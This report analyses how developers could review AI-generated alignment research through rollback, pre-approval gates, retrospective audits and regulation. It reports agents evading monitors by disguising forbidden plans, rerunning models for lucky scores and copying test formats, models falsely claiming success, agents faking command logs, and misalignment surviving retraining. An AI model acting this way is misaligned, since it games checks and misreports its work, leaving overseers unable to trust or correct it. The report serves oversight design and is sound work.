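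The developer first trains a model as well as it can. At several points it audits the model with many methods at once, such as examining its internal activity and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If an audit turns up a warning sign, researchers look for the cause in the training data, the logs and earlier versions of the model. They then undo as much of the later training as necessary, change it and train again. They repeat this until the warning signs stop. They keep monitoring the model after release, and if a new warning sign appears, they look for its cause in the same way.

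The essay offers one modest example, in which tests on partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 showed that the model was cheating on programming tasks. Anthropic adjusted the training, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The released model still took related shortcuts, which could be frustrating.

If this approach works, r is high for everything before release, and few results need prior approval. The essay gives several reasons it might not work. Each round of testing and retraining favours models that pass the tests, which may include dangerous models that the tests miss. The author thinks a developer with a full set of excellent tests might repeat the loop thousands of times without much harm, but that with only two or three tests and some bad luck, a handful of rounds could be too many. Each retraining may also mean throwing away a large part of an expensive run. The argument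 covers only systems at roughly the level of human experts, and the author expects its assumptions to start failing for systems well beyond that.

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute are more pessimistic about correcting mistakes by trial and error. They accept that this has worked in physics, where many scientists believed that light travelled through a "luminiferous aether" until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. Believing in the aether for a few more decades did little damage. In alignment, an overconfident assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone discovers the mistake. Charlie Griffin, also of the institute, suggests in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* that this lack of safe feedback could make alignment research harder to automate than capabilities research.

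The two sides agree that nobody can yet prove a powerful model safe, and that some harms would be permanent. They disagree about whether tests would reveal a dangerous model before it caused such harm. The bumpers essay argues that a model would find it extremely hard to evade half a dozen good tests, because it would have to hide its intentions from researchers who can read its reasoning and inspect its internal activity, and tell real opportunities from staged ones. That is a good reason not to worry too much about deliberate evasion by models at this level. It is a weaker answer to Bowkis and colleagues, who are concerned with mistakes in the research, because a test that measures the wrong thing can miss a dangerous model even if the model isn't trying to evade it.

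The essay calls for "largely-independent lines of defense", and AI-generated research could weaken that independence. Suppose each of six tests has an 80% chance of catching a dangerous model. If their failures are unrelated, all six will miss it in about one case in 16,000. If the same agents built all six on the same mistaken assumption, they could all miss it in one case in five.

The case for prior approval is stronger for results that change the tests than for results that change the model. Developers can recover from a flawed training method as long as the tests still work, but a flawed test makes recovery less likely for every training method that relies on it.

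Researchers at Anthropic have responded that some alignment work is comparatively safe to automate because an objective benchmark scores it, so catching errors does not depend on fallible human judgement. That is a good reason to let agents experiment freely against the benchmark. But someone still has to decide whether a better score means a more honest model, because the benchmark does not measure that.

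### Misbehaviour that survives retraining

Experiments on older models deliberately trained to behave badly suggest that retraining can hide a problem without removing it. The experiments use emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave in unrelated situations. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, which had this effect, and then trained it on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest behaviour.

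After this treatment, the model gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test questions. But when the researchers added a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's question) about coding, misaligned answers became ten times as common, at 0.41%. The original GPT-4o, without the bad training, gave none. Most of the remaining misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions.

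A rate of 0.41% is about four answers in a thousand, and these were test questions in an artificial setting. It matters more for rollback that a developer using only the usual test would have concluded that the correction had worked. The failure appeared only in a context that resembled the original bad training, and a developer that doesn't know what caused a problem may not know where to look.

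The experiment added good training on top of bad, whereas the bumpers essay proposes returning to a point before the bad training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) gives some support to going back. It evaluated more than a million responses from models at different stages of training and found that the models learned their intended task before they became misaligned. An earlier copy may therefore have the skill the developer wanted without the misbehaviour, but this helps only if the developer saved copies often enough and can tell when the misbehaviour began.

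*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reports that models often lose their safety behaviour when they are trained further, even if the new data includes safety examples. The researchers attribute this partly to stock refusals, which a model learns easily but which have little connection to the meaning of the request, and which later training easily disturbs. Responses written to suit each request, in language closer to what the model would normally produce, lasted better.

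These findings are a reason to assign different recovery rates to different corrections. A developer that retrains from a clean copy can claim a fairly high rate. If it patches the finished model instead, it should claim a lower rate, and a still lower one if it plans further training afterwards. Once the weights are public, other people may accidentally remove the safety behaviour while adapting the model to their own work.

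### When waiting is the irreversible choice

A developer often cannot pick up where it left off after a delay. This report has so far assumed that it can, and has treated each day of delay as equally harmful. The post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that postponing an action often reduces its benefits gradually and sometimes means missing an important window. The OECD chapter makes a similar point about climate change. Spending on emission cuts is hard to recover if warming turns out less serious than feared, but the warming that occurs while governments wait is hard to reverse too.

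The bumpers essay applies this to safety research, arguing that developers who are slow to trust early AI systems with important research may miss the chance to prepare for much more powerful ones. So even someone who cares only about preventing a catastrophe has a reason to worry about delay. The argument is strongest when more powerful systems will arrive on a fixed schedule whatever the reviewers do, and weaker if the same review also delays those systems, because then the preparation time isn't lost.

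The inequality can account for this if c includes the harm that continues while a useful result waits. Suppose agents develop a better tool for monitoring the company's other agents, and each day without it allows an expected $200,000 of additional harm. With the ordinary $100,000 a day, a ten-day review would cost $3 million. If rollback could recover nothing, the gate would be worthwhile only if the loss from a flawed tool exceeded $100 million, three times the earlier figure.

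The developer may also be able to make the use easier to reverse by running the new monitor alongside the old one, so that most of what the new one missed would still trigger an alarm. If that raised the recovery rate to 90%, the break-even loss would be $1 billion, and there would be little reason to delay using the new monitor. The developer can still wait for a reviewer's approval before switching off the old one, since running it for another ten days costs very little.

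## Running a pre-approval gate

No outside body yet runs a pre-approval gate. The closest working example is an automated gate in an experiment that Anthropic researchers published in August 2026. Monitoring software had to approve each training method before AI agents could run it. The researchers then searched the agents' complete records for cheating, which gives some idea of what such a check misses.

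### Anthropic's study of automated alignment researchers

Chen and colleagues had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten ways AI models misbehave. Four involve honesty: deceiving users, agreeing with their mistakes (sycophancy), making claims a source does not support, and hiding uncertainty. Two involve obeying the wrong instructions, either harmful requests in disguise (jailbreaks) or commands hidden in a document (prompt injection). The other four are power seeking, social bias, privacy violations and reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole in a task instead of doing what the user wanted.

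The agents practised on small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours, and each attempt trained a model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A method's score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed, combined over three to five public tests. A method had to improve results on every test to score above zero, so agents could not score well by working only on the easy ones.

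The best methods closed from 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) to 96% (for reward hacking). On all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a test that the agents had never seen. The methods kept working on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced almost every failure in Petri, a tool in which one model talks to another and tries to provoke bad behaviour.

The largest models in that comparison had about 14 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model is likely to have. An early test was closer to production conditions. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours writing training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model, and closed 65% of the gap. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full training, closed 72%. Chen and colleagues caution that the result covers only the ten failures they measured, and that they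 did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training.

For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours each. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap over several runs, while six researchers' ideas averaged 20%.

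The comparison favored the agents, which could see their scores and try again about 150 times, while the humans submitted their ideas once. But Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from a human idea, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. So on problems with good tests, a developer can cheaply produce far more methods than outsiders could rerun.

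### The check before each run and the check afterwards

Before training, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method. One monitor, which also ran on Opus 4.8, read the code and enforced three rules. Agents could not use training data written by themselves or by another frontier model, use test data in any form, or have a larger model generate data. A second monitor rejected the method if the code differed materially from the paper or the paper left out something a reader would need to repeat the work. Approval covered only that exact code, and the scoring program would not score code that lacked approval.

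After each run, another monitor read everything the agent had done, including its written reasoning. Claude Sonnet 5 rated each part of the record from 1 (legitimate research) to 5 (a cheat the agent had carried out). Opus 4.8 then reviewed in full any record with a part rated 4 or higher. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 records (2.4%) and excluded the methods involved.

In 26 of the 39 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. In 10, it built training data that copied the format of a test while trying to keep the monitor from noticing. In 8, it disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewer would accept it. Some agents did more than one of these. Only one of the 39 entries reached the top three for its failure, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. None became a method the study reported.

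The first check could not have caught the reruns. The code broke none of the three rules, and the agents cheated by running it unchanged repeatedly and keeping the best score. The disguised plans are more worrying for anyone designing a gate, because the agents wrote their descriptions with the reviewer in mind. A monitor that reads only the code and the description may accept the cover story. The later monitor could also read the reasoning in which the agent made it up.

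However, the 39 cases are not a count of the first check's mistakes, because the later check applied wider rules and included attempts that the first had blocked or the agent had abandoned. Chen and colleagues do not report how many forbidden methods got past the first check, so nobody can calculate its catch rate from the study. The 2.4% also leaves out any cheating that both checks missed. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its misbehaviour in its reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of future models.

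All of this was internal review. Anthropic's models checked Anthropic's agents under rules written by the researchers running the experiment, and the first check used the same model that had proposed the methods. Outsiders would be more independent, but they would do worse than the later monitor if the developer gave them only the code and a paper.

### What the developer submits

The invented deception method from the first section, which cut deceptive answers from 20% to 5%, shows what a complete submission contains:

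| Item | In the example | Why the reviewer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Deceptive answers fall from 20% to 5% on new questions | Fixes what the evidence has to show |
| Intended use | Training the next model, but not as evidence that it is honest | Determines how strong the evidence must be |
| Code and data | The exact versions the agents used | Lets the reviewer repeat the work and look for copied test questions |
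| Logs | Every run, with the agents' reasoning | Reveals reruns and concealed plans |
| Failed attempts | All 40 methods the agents tried, with scores | Shows how much of the gain could be luck |
| Judgement calls | How the agent decided which answers were deceptive | Points to choices that could change the result |

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. A single result needs all four on a smaller scale. Developers may leave out the argument because a good score can seem to need no explanation. In this example, the argument would have to explain why lower scores on honesty tests mean that the model deceives people less, rather than just that it has learned to recognise the tests.

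The failed attempts matter because the best of many scores is usually too high. Suppose agents try 150 methods that do nothing, and chance typically moves each score by 2 points. The best of the 150 will still appear to improve the model by about 5 points, and a reviewer who saw only that method would have no reason to doubt it.

Developers should also have to record the claim before they know the outcome. In the August study, each agent's paper received a permanent identifier before training and appeared unchanged beside the result, so the agent could not rewrite its reasons to fit the result. This adds almost no work, and a gate could require it for any experiment whose results the developer might want to use.

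### What the reviewer reruns

A reviewer cannot repeat all the work, but does not need to. Retraining the small model a few times with new random seeds would show whether the original score was luck. Testing it on 200 new questions would then be enough to confirm a large effect. If 5% of its answers were deceptive, compared with 20% for an untreated model, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 2% to 9% and 15% to 26%.

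The new questions should differ in kind from those the agents used. Chen and colleagues chose hidden tests that changed the scenario, the subject or the format. For prompt injection, the agents worked on text-based tests, while the hidden test had the model use software tools. They also found that when agents worked to improve results on a single test, their methods did not carry over to others. For the deception method, the reviewer might put the model in a simulated job where it could gain by misleading a customer.

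Outsiders usually can't afford to repeat a large training run. The developer can run the larger test itself, as long as the reviewer chooses the random seeds and keeps the questions secret until the model is ready.

### How much proof is enough

The August study also shows how a reasonable standard can let through more than it seems to. Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if the model's general abilities fell by a statistically significant amount. Instruction-following scores fell on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Every method still passed because the test, with only 200 questions, could not detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. They acknowledge that the check ruled out a collapse but did not establish that the model's abilities were unchanged.

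A gate should therefore put the burden of proof on the developer. The reviewer decides in advance how large a drop is acceptable, and the developer has to show with 95% confidence that the real drop is smaller. This takes much more testing, because halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions. Detecting a 3-point drop instead of a 12-point one would take about 3,200 questions instead of 200.

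The standard of proof should also depend on the intended use. A developer that keeps a copy of the earlier model might only have to show that the deception method probably helps and does no serious damage before training with it. A developer that wants to cite the method as evidence of honesty in a release decision should also have to rule out the most plausible other explanation, that the model recognises the tests. Requiring that much proof for every use would stop people from trying methods they could easily abandon.

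### Decisions, deadlines and silence

A reviewer who can only say yes or no will sometimes have to refuse a useful method because the developer has claimed too much for it. The reviewer should instead be able to approve the method for a named use, approve it with conditions, request specific evidence, or refuse it. A condition might be to keep the old monitoring tool running or to try the method first on a model that nobody will use. As in the August study, approval should lapse if anyone changes the code.

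Reviewers can also ask for a simpler method. The agents' methods became more complicated during each run, and scores rose too, but at any given stage the more complicated methods did not reliably score higher. A simpler version may work just as well and take less time to review.

The developer needs a deadline to plan its training runs. The test in the previous section gives a starting point. With the invented figures used there, a change to a training recipe justified a review of about three days. The review period should start when the submission is complete, and the reviewer should be able to extend it only once, with written reasons. Without that limit, a reviewer could keep restarting the period by asking for another experiment.

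A pre-approval gate also needs a rule for what happens if reviewers miss the deadline. If results are approved by default, slow reviewers cannot hold up good work, and they have a reason to concentrate on the results that worry them. But a developer could then get a weak result through by submitting it when reviewers are busiest, and the gate would offer the least protection when agents were producing the most research. If results are refused by default, the protection remains, but reviewers can block a result without explaining why, and useful safety work may be delayed only because they are short of staff.

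The US Food and Drug Administration uses both rules. A company may start testing a new drug on people 30 days after it applies, unless the agency objects, but it may not sell the drug until the agency approves it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warns in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI could overwhelm the approval stage. He says a drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the whole regulatory process, and he expects AI to "jam or overload" the system unless governments reform it.

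The same division makes sense for safety research. The invented figures from the previous section assume a 5% chance of a flaw. Using an unreviewed method in a training recipe has an expected loss of only $500,000, because the developer can undo most of the damage. At $100,000 a day, a delay of more than five days would cost more than that, even if waiting removed the risk entirely. Releasing a model's weights based on an unreviewed result has an expected loss of $250 million. On the same assumption, waiting would be worthwhile for up to 50 days even if each day cost $5 million.

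A reviewer's silence should therefore count as approval for uses that the developer can easily undo, and as refusal for the successor model and the release of weights. A result approved by silence should be labeled "unreviewed", and the developer should not be able to cite it later as work that outsiders have checked. Where silence means refusal, the developer should be able to take an overdue case to a second reviewer, who must either decide it or explain publicly why no decision is possible. Neither rule does much to clear a persistent backlog. That requires more reviewers or fewer submissions.

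### Why a gate that keeps up can still pass bad work

Suppose the reviewers meet every deadline. With the invented catch rate of 60%, they approve 97 of every 100 results, and the chance of a flaw falls from 5% before review to about 2% among approved results. With a catch rate of 20%, they would approve 99, including 4 flawed ones, and the developer would learn almost nothing from an approval. Bowkis and colleagues give three reasons why the catch rate may be lower for AI-generated research than for work by people.

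Their first reason is that developers train agents partly on human approval, which tends to remove the mistakes people notice and leave the ones they overlook. Companies' own reports give some idea of how often models misrepresent their work under pressure. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Such tasks encourage this behaviour more than ordinary research does, and newer models have since replaced both models. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch, but they expect errors to become harder to catch as agents take on work that people find harder to judge.

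A gate can add to this effect if developers resubmit refused work. If reviewers catch 60% of flawed results, a flawed result has a 40% chance of passing on the first attempt and a 78% chance of passing within three, assuming it goes to new reviewers each time and their mistakes are unrelated. Each resubmission should therefore include the earlier refusals and a list of what has changed since.

The second reason is that agents make unexpected mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that tests whether a model is scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py". If the model can see the name, it can detect that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might check the statistics carefully and never look at the file names. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, which could reveal a test in places no human would think to check.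 Such mistakes may be easy to correct once found. Reviewers should keep a shared list of them, and software can check new submissions against it.

Finally, agents may produce arguments that people cannot evaluate because they rely on unfamiliar concepts or on patterns in more data than anyone could read. Bowkis and colleagues have in mind research on systems far more capable than people. The methods in the August study were much more conventional, and 98% of those for sycophancy followed one published technique. If reviewers receive an argument they can't follow, they should say so and refuse it for any use that is hard to undo. This will block some correct results, but approval from reviewers who did not understand the work would provide no protection.

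Bowkis and colleagues also describe errors that arise when people combine individually sound results, which no review of single results can catch.

### Work that experiments or proofs can check

Reviewers can approve work more safely when a proof or an experiment can settle whether it succeeded. Such work includes the crisp tasks from the first section and the methods that Chen and colleagues scored with objective tests.

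A formal proof offers the most protection. If an agent writes it for a proof checker, a program that verifies every step, the reviewer doesn't have to follow the argument, only decide whether the theorem is useful. For example, a theorem might establish that an agent cannot run a command without leaving a record, which would help anyone monitoring the agent. But nobody has a formal definition of honesty that would let an agent prove a model honest.

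Experiments can save reviewers time in a similar way. If reviewers examine a test thoroughly and approve it, they can then approve methods that pass it without studying how they work. In the August study, this would have meant reviewing ten sets of tests instead of 1,601 methods. But every approval would then depend on the tests, and agents that try hundreds of methods are likely to find the tests' weaknesses. In an additional run on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues made the agents propose more original methods. The winning method scored at least as well as usual on the tests where the agents were trying to raise their scores, but it did worse in Petri's simulated conversations.

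Reviewers at the gate can quickly approve narrow claims, such as that a method raises a certain score, and spend most of their time on broad ones, such as that the method makes the model honest.

### A public power to block training or release

A gate that exists only by agreement is weak, because the developer can end the agreement when a refusal becomes expensive. That is one reason to give a government the power to block releases. In the June essay, Amodei proposed a system modelled on aviation regulation. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a certain level of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the tests found an unacceptable risk. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) noted that this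 went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to protect its own position.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation. One would extend the power to training and to use inside the company, which the June proposal had not covered, so that it applied to a model that helps build its successor before its own release. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei also argues that liability is not enough without regulation. Mowshowitz agrees because "the incentives do not line up". Shavell's model leads to the same conclusion for companies that could cause more harm than they could pay for.

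A government could also misuse the power. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing national security concerns it did not define. Whether or not the order was justified, a company can't correct a problem it hasn't been told about. Amodei proposes a defined administrative process and protection against political favouritism. A legal gate would need at least written reasons, deadlines and a right of appeal.

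These powers would apply to whole models rather than individual research results, but a regulator would rely on many such results. If agents had designed the tests for loss of control, a flaw in those tests could lead the regulator to approve a dangerous model. Reviewing the results that support an application would therefore be useful even where the law does not cover research.

### Whether safety cases are too contestable

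The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, doubts that this kind of approval can control the pace of AI. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, describes a system in which a company must convince outside auditors, before deploying a model, that the model will not cause harm or escape control. If the company fails to convince them, it must halt development until it has dealt with their concerns.

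Westover objects that such a system acts too late and covers too little. It is like driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. Thieves could also steal a company's research methods and use them dangerously, even if the company never deployed a dangerous model. Amodei now proposes letting the regulator block training as well as release. This would partly answer the objection by letting the regulator act earlier, but it would not stop the theft of research the company had already done.

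The other main objection is harder to answer. Nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe, so auditors would have to rely on disputed judgements. Companies would press them to approve, and the auditors would find it hard to resist without a clear standard. Westover expects that companies would carry on much as before, "but now with a stamp of approval".

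This problem is serious for a gate on releases and less so for a gate on single results. Reviewers can settle whether deceptive answers fell from 20% to 5% by running the test again, but rerunning a test won't settle whether the finished model is safe to release. A developer that wins approval for fifty narrow claims will be tempted to present them as approval of the broad one, which is another reason for reviewers to state in each decision which use it covers. Publishing how many submissions the reviewers refuse would also help outsiders notice if the gate had become a formality.

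Not everyone at the AI Futures Project opposes giving governments this power. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports a power to block both training and release, although disputed judgements are probably unavoidable given the current science. Lifland sees "many huge problems" with the power but considers it better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work. According to elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, favours blocking the internal use of models, mostly as part of a system of risk assessments.

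The group prefers to limit computing power instead. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies publish how they use their computing power, independent auditors verify the figures, and no more than 15% of that power go to research that makes models more capable. They estimate very roughly that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by a year, which they consider too little on its own.

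Under a cap, auditors would not have to judge whether a particular model is safe, but they would still have to decide which work counts as capabilities research. Larsen and Dean admit that they have no crisp definition and that many cases are unclear. Mistakes would usually matter less than in safety case reviews, though, because misclassifying one project would shift a company's total only slightly, while wrongly accepting a safety case could let a dangerous model through.

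## Running a retrospective audit

In a retrospective audit, the developer can use a result at once, and outside auditors later draw a sample of results to check. If the auditors fall behind, the research continues but corrections come late. Corrections are possible only if the developer keeps records that nobody can secretly change and notes what depends on each result. The auditors rerun the sampled work or question the people who accepted it. If they find a flawed result, they trace everything it has affected and order a rollback.

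### Keeping records that auditors can trust

An auditor who arrives three months after an experiment must rely almost entirely on its records. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format for these records. Every experiment log, version of the code and claim gets a permanent identifier and a hash, a short string computed from a file's contents that changes if even one character of the file changes. Events go into a log that accepts additions but no edits, so if someone withdraws a claim, both the claim and the withdrawal stay visible. The log also keeps rejected attempts and human approvals.

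Hashes protect the records only if someone outside the company holds a copy of the hashes. Otherwise, an insider could change a file, compute a new hash and replace the old one. The developer could send the auditors one hash a day covering the whole log. This would take almost no effort and reveal none of the research, but the auditors could later check that the log they received was the one that existed on that day.

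A hash cannot show that a record was true in the first place. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. It reports that some agents had learned to run one command while the record showed another, and it identifies such fakes in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All of these were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler fakes. Agents also edited log files they could reach, which had no effect because a separate system recorded the transcripts. A developer should likewise keep its audit log on a separate system that agents cannot reach.

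### Listing what depends on each result

Most tracking software for AI agents records which program called which model, and when. Yin and colleagues point out that such a log can be complete and still not show that a later draft reused a result someone had already invalidated. They would link each item to the items it came from, and separately link each claim to its evidence. These links can conflict, as when a sentence comes from an earlier draft but the data it cites contradict it.

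For the invented method that seemed to make a model less deceptive, the dependency record might look like this:

| Later work | How it depends on the method | Correction if the method is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Developer trained it with the method | Retrain from a copy saved before that stage |
| Later training stages | Agents tuned them around the method | Repeat the tuning |
| Monitoring | Staff dropped a check because they thought deception was rare | Restore the check |
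| Overall safety assessment | Cites the method as a reason to expect honesty | Remove the reason and reassess |
| Training data for the successor | The new model wrote some of it | Set the data aside and replace it |

Suppose auditors discover that the method only teaches a model to recognise honesty tests. They could tell the developer to stop using the method and retrain the model. But without a dependency record, everyone might forget that the monitoring team had dropped a check because of the method, and the gap in monitoring would remain.

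Software can record which data went into a training run, but not that a researcher became less worried after reading a chart. The developer could require staff to name the results they relied on whenever they approve a training run, remove a safeguard or sign a safety assessment. Auditors could then test this record by choosing a few past decisions, asking the people involved which results had persuaded them, and checking whether the record lists those results.

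The list of work that depends on a flawed result can grow quickly. Suppose that each month, one new item builds on the flawed result and one more builds on each item that already depends on it. Seven items would depend on the result after three months, and 63 after six. A developer that cannot keep a full record should at least track the results behind its training and release decisions. Yin and colleagues concede that developers may not be able to adopt their format in full soon, and offer a shorter list of minimum requirements.

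### How many results to audit

The auditors should finalize the list of results before drawing the sample, and the developer should not know in advance which results they will pick. Otherwise the developer could tidy up those results or leave awkward ones off the list.

The number of audits depends on the share of results that are flawed, f, and the catch rate, d. The chance that a randomly chosen result is flawed and that the reviewer recognises the flaw is f × d. The chance that one audit finds nothing is therefore 1 − f × d, and the chance that n audits all find nothing is (1 − f × d)ⁿ. If the auditors want a chance P of finding at least one flaw, they need (1 − f × d)ⁿ to equal 1 − P. Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

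**n = ln(1 − P) ÷ ln(1 − f × d)**

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of their agents' records. This figure serves as an example of a low rate, although it is not the same as the share of accepted results that are flawed. If f is 2.4% and the reviewer catches every flaw, 95 audits are needed for a 90% chance of finding at least one. If the reviewer catches only half of the flaws, 191 are needed.

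Bodkin and colleagues published the figures for a perfect reviewer at rates of 5%, 10% and 25%. The table adds the 2.4% rate and a column for a reviewer who catches half:

| Share of results flawed | 50% chance of finding one | 90% chance | 99% chance | 90% chance if the reviewer catches half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | 29 | 95 | 190 | 191 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 | 91 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 | 45 |
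| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 | 18 |

The total number of results does not appear in the formula. Ninety-five audits give about the same chance of finding a flaw among 4,000 results as among 40,000, which makes sampling attractive when research is growing quickly. (If the sample is a large part of a small pool, slightly fewer audits are enough.)

The formula also treats the catch rate as the same for every flaw. A reviewer with a 50% catch rate might always spot coding errors and never spot misleading honesty tests. Extra audits by that reviewer would find more coding errors but would still miss the misleading tests.

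### Finding one flaw and finding them all

The invented developer has 20 flawed results among the 400 from its first month. If its reviewers, who catch 60% of flaws, audit 100 results at random, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one flaw. On average they will find three, so 17 flawed results stay in use. By the twelfth month the developer produces 1,141 results, about 57 of them flawed, and reviewers who audit 100 will still find only three on average.

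Even if the reviewers could examine all 400 results, they would miss eight of the 20 flaws on average. Their chance of catching all 20 would be about 1 in 27,000.

A random sample is therefore a good way to detect problems in the developer's research process, but a poor way to find every bad result. Once auditors find a flaw, they can look for others like it. For example, if one method used training data that resembled the honesty tests, the dependency record should list every other method that used the same tests, which the auditors can then check.

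Auditors should be careful about what they conclude from finding no flaws. If 5% of results are flawed and auditors catch 60% of those, auditing 100 results will turn up nothing about one time in 20. If they catch only 20%, that happens more than one time in three. A developer that publishes a clean audit should publish the measured catch rate with it.

Bodkin and colleagues would let auditors choose some work because it is important or novel, or because signs suggest that people hardly looked at it. Auditors would draw the rest at random and report the two groups separately. Looking for suspicious results will probably uncover more flaws per audit, but only the random group can show whether the overall rate of flaws is rising.

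How often to audit is a separate choice. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) compare annual, quarterly and continuous audits in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. They expect findings about a company's governance to last longest and findings about a model's behaviour to go out of date fastest, because models and the techniques for attacking them keep changing. They also cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. At that pace, an annual audit would cover about three releases, and by the time it found a flaw, agents might already have based a lot of further work on the flawed research. Quarterly audits would suit safety research better, even though each one interrupts the developer's staff.

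### Rerunning the work

Auditors can begin with simple factual checks on each result in the sample. *ScientistOne* (2026) applies four to AI-written research papers, checking whether the scores can be reproduced, whether the code breaks the rules of the task, whether the references exist, and whether the code does what the paper describes. It audited 75 papers from five autonomous research systems and found problems with every baseline system. In the worst case, 21% of the references were to publications that did not exist. Some papers described algorithms that were missing from the code, and some programs exploited the scoring method instead of solving the task. The researchers were also presenting their own system, designed to avoid these failures, so they had an interest in finding them elsewhere.

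Software can do much of this checking. *Beyond the Text* (2026) describes ReAgent, a tool that looks for the code behind each claim and runs it to see whether the results agree. But the deception method could pass all of these checks even if the model had only learned to recognise honesty tests.

AI can also help people search the records. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system for subjects such as astronomy and biology that saves every step its agents take. Separate "audit agents" can read those records, answer a scientist's questions and rerun analyses. When the researchers planted errors in the system's claims, an auditing model scored 96.5% on F1, a measure that falls with both missed errors and false alarms. In a study with people, the share of reported findings that matched planted errors was nine times as high for participants with an audit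 agent as for those with only the paper and the code.

That difference is large, but the errors were planted, and the comparison doesn't separate the AI's help from the benefit of the fuller records it could search.

An earlier experiment gives some evidence on how access alone affects an audit. For Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, researchers secretly trained a model to do whatever it believed would earn a high score from another model, and to hide that objective. Four teams then investigated the model. The three teams that could see the training data found the objective, and one researcher on the best team needed only 90 minutes. The team without the data failed. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and a small part of the training data was enough to explain the model's behavior, which may not be true of a real flaw. Still, an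 auditor who agrees to work without the training data should expect to catch fewer flaws.

### Comprehension audits

Auditors can also question the people who accepted the work. In the comprehension audits proposed by Bodkin and colleagues, the staff responsible for a piece of AI-assisted research explain it to outsiders without AI help. The meeting lasts about 90 minutes and resembles a thesis defence. Staff may use software to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers.

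The people who approved the work must show a deep understanding of the design, how the code behaves, and why they made the main decisions. They need only be well acquainted with the findings and their analysis. The knowledge can be spread across the team, as long as each important part has at least one person who can explain it. The grade should reflect what they understood when they approved the work, so the auditors give little notice and look for notes and records of decisions from that time.

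| Outcome | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Pass | Work continues, perhaps with recommendations |
| Conditional pass | A manager must close a less important gap by a deadline |
| Failure | Development of the work stops, and so does any release that depends on it, until auditors confirm that staff have fixed the problem |
| The meeting does not take place in time | The same restrictions apply until it does |
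| Repeated failures, or failures in critical systems | The unit loses its authority to release systems and must roll back affected releases |

Staff can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force while it decides. Work starts without approval, but if it fails an audit, any work that depends on it needs approval before it can proceed.

Retrospective audits address the problem of review falling behind output. Bodkin and colleagues found signs of this in open-source projects, where reviewers' comments have not kept up with the amount of code. Audits could even improve work that the auditors never sample, if researchers are more careful when they know they might be audited. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully.

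A team can understand a result perfectly and still be wrong. Errors of scientific judgement do not count as failures under the proposal, although auditors should mention them in their recommendations. A researcher who could explain every step of the deception method, and sincerely believed that honesty tests measure honesty, could therefore pass the audit. Comprehension audits would catch only people who approved work they had not understood, so auditors also need to rerun some of the work.

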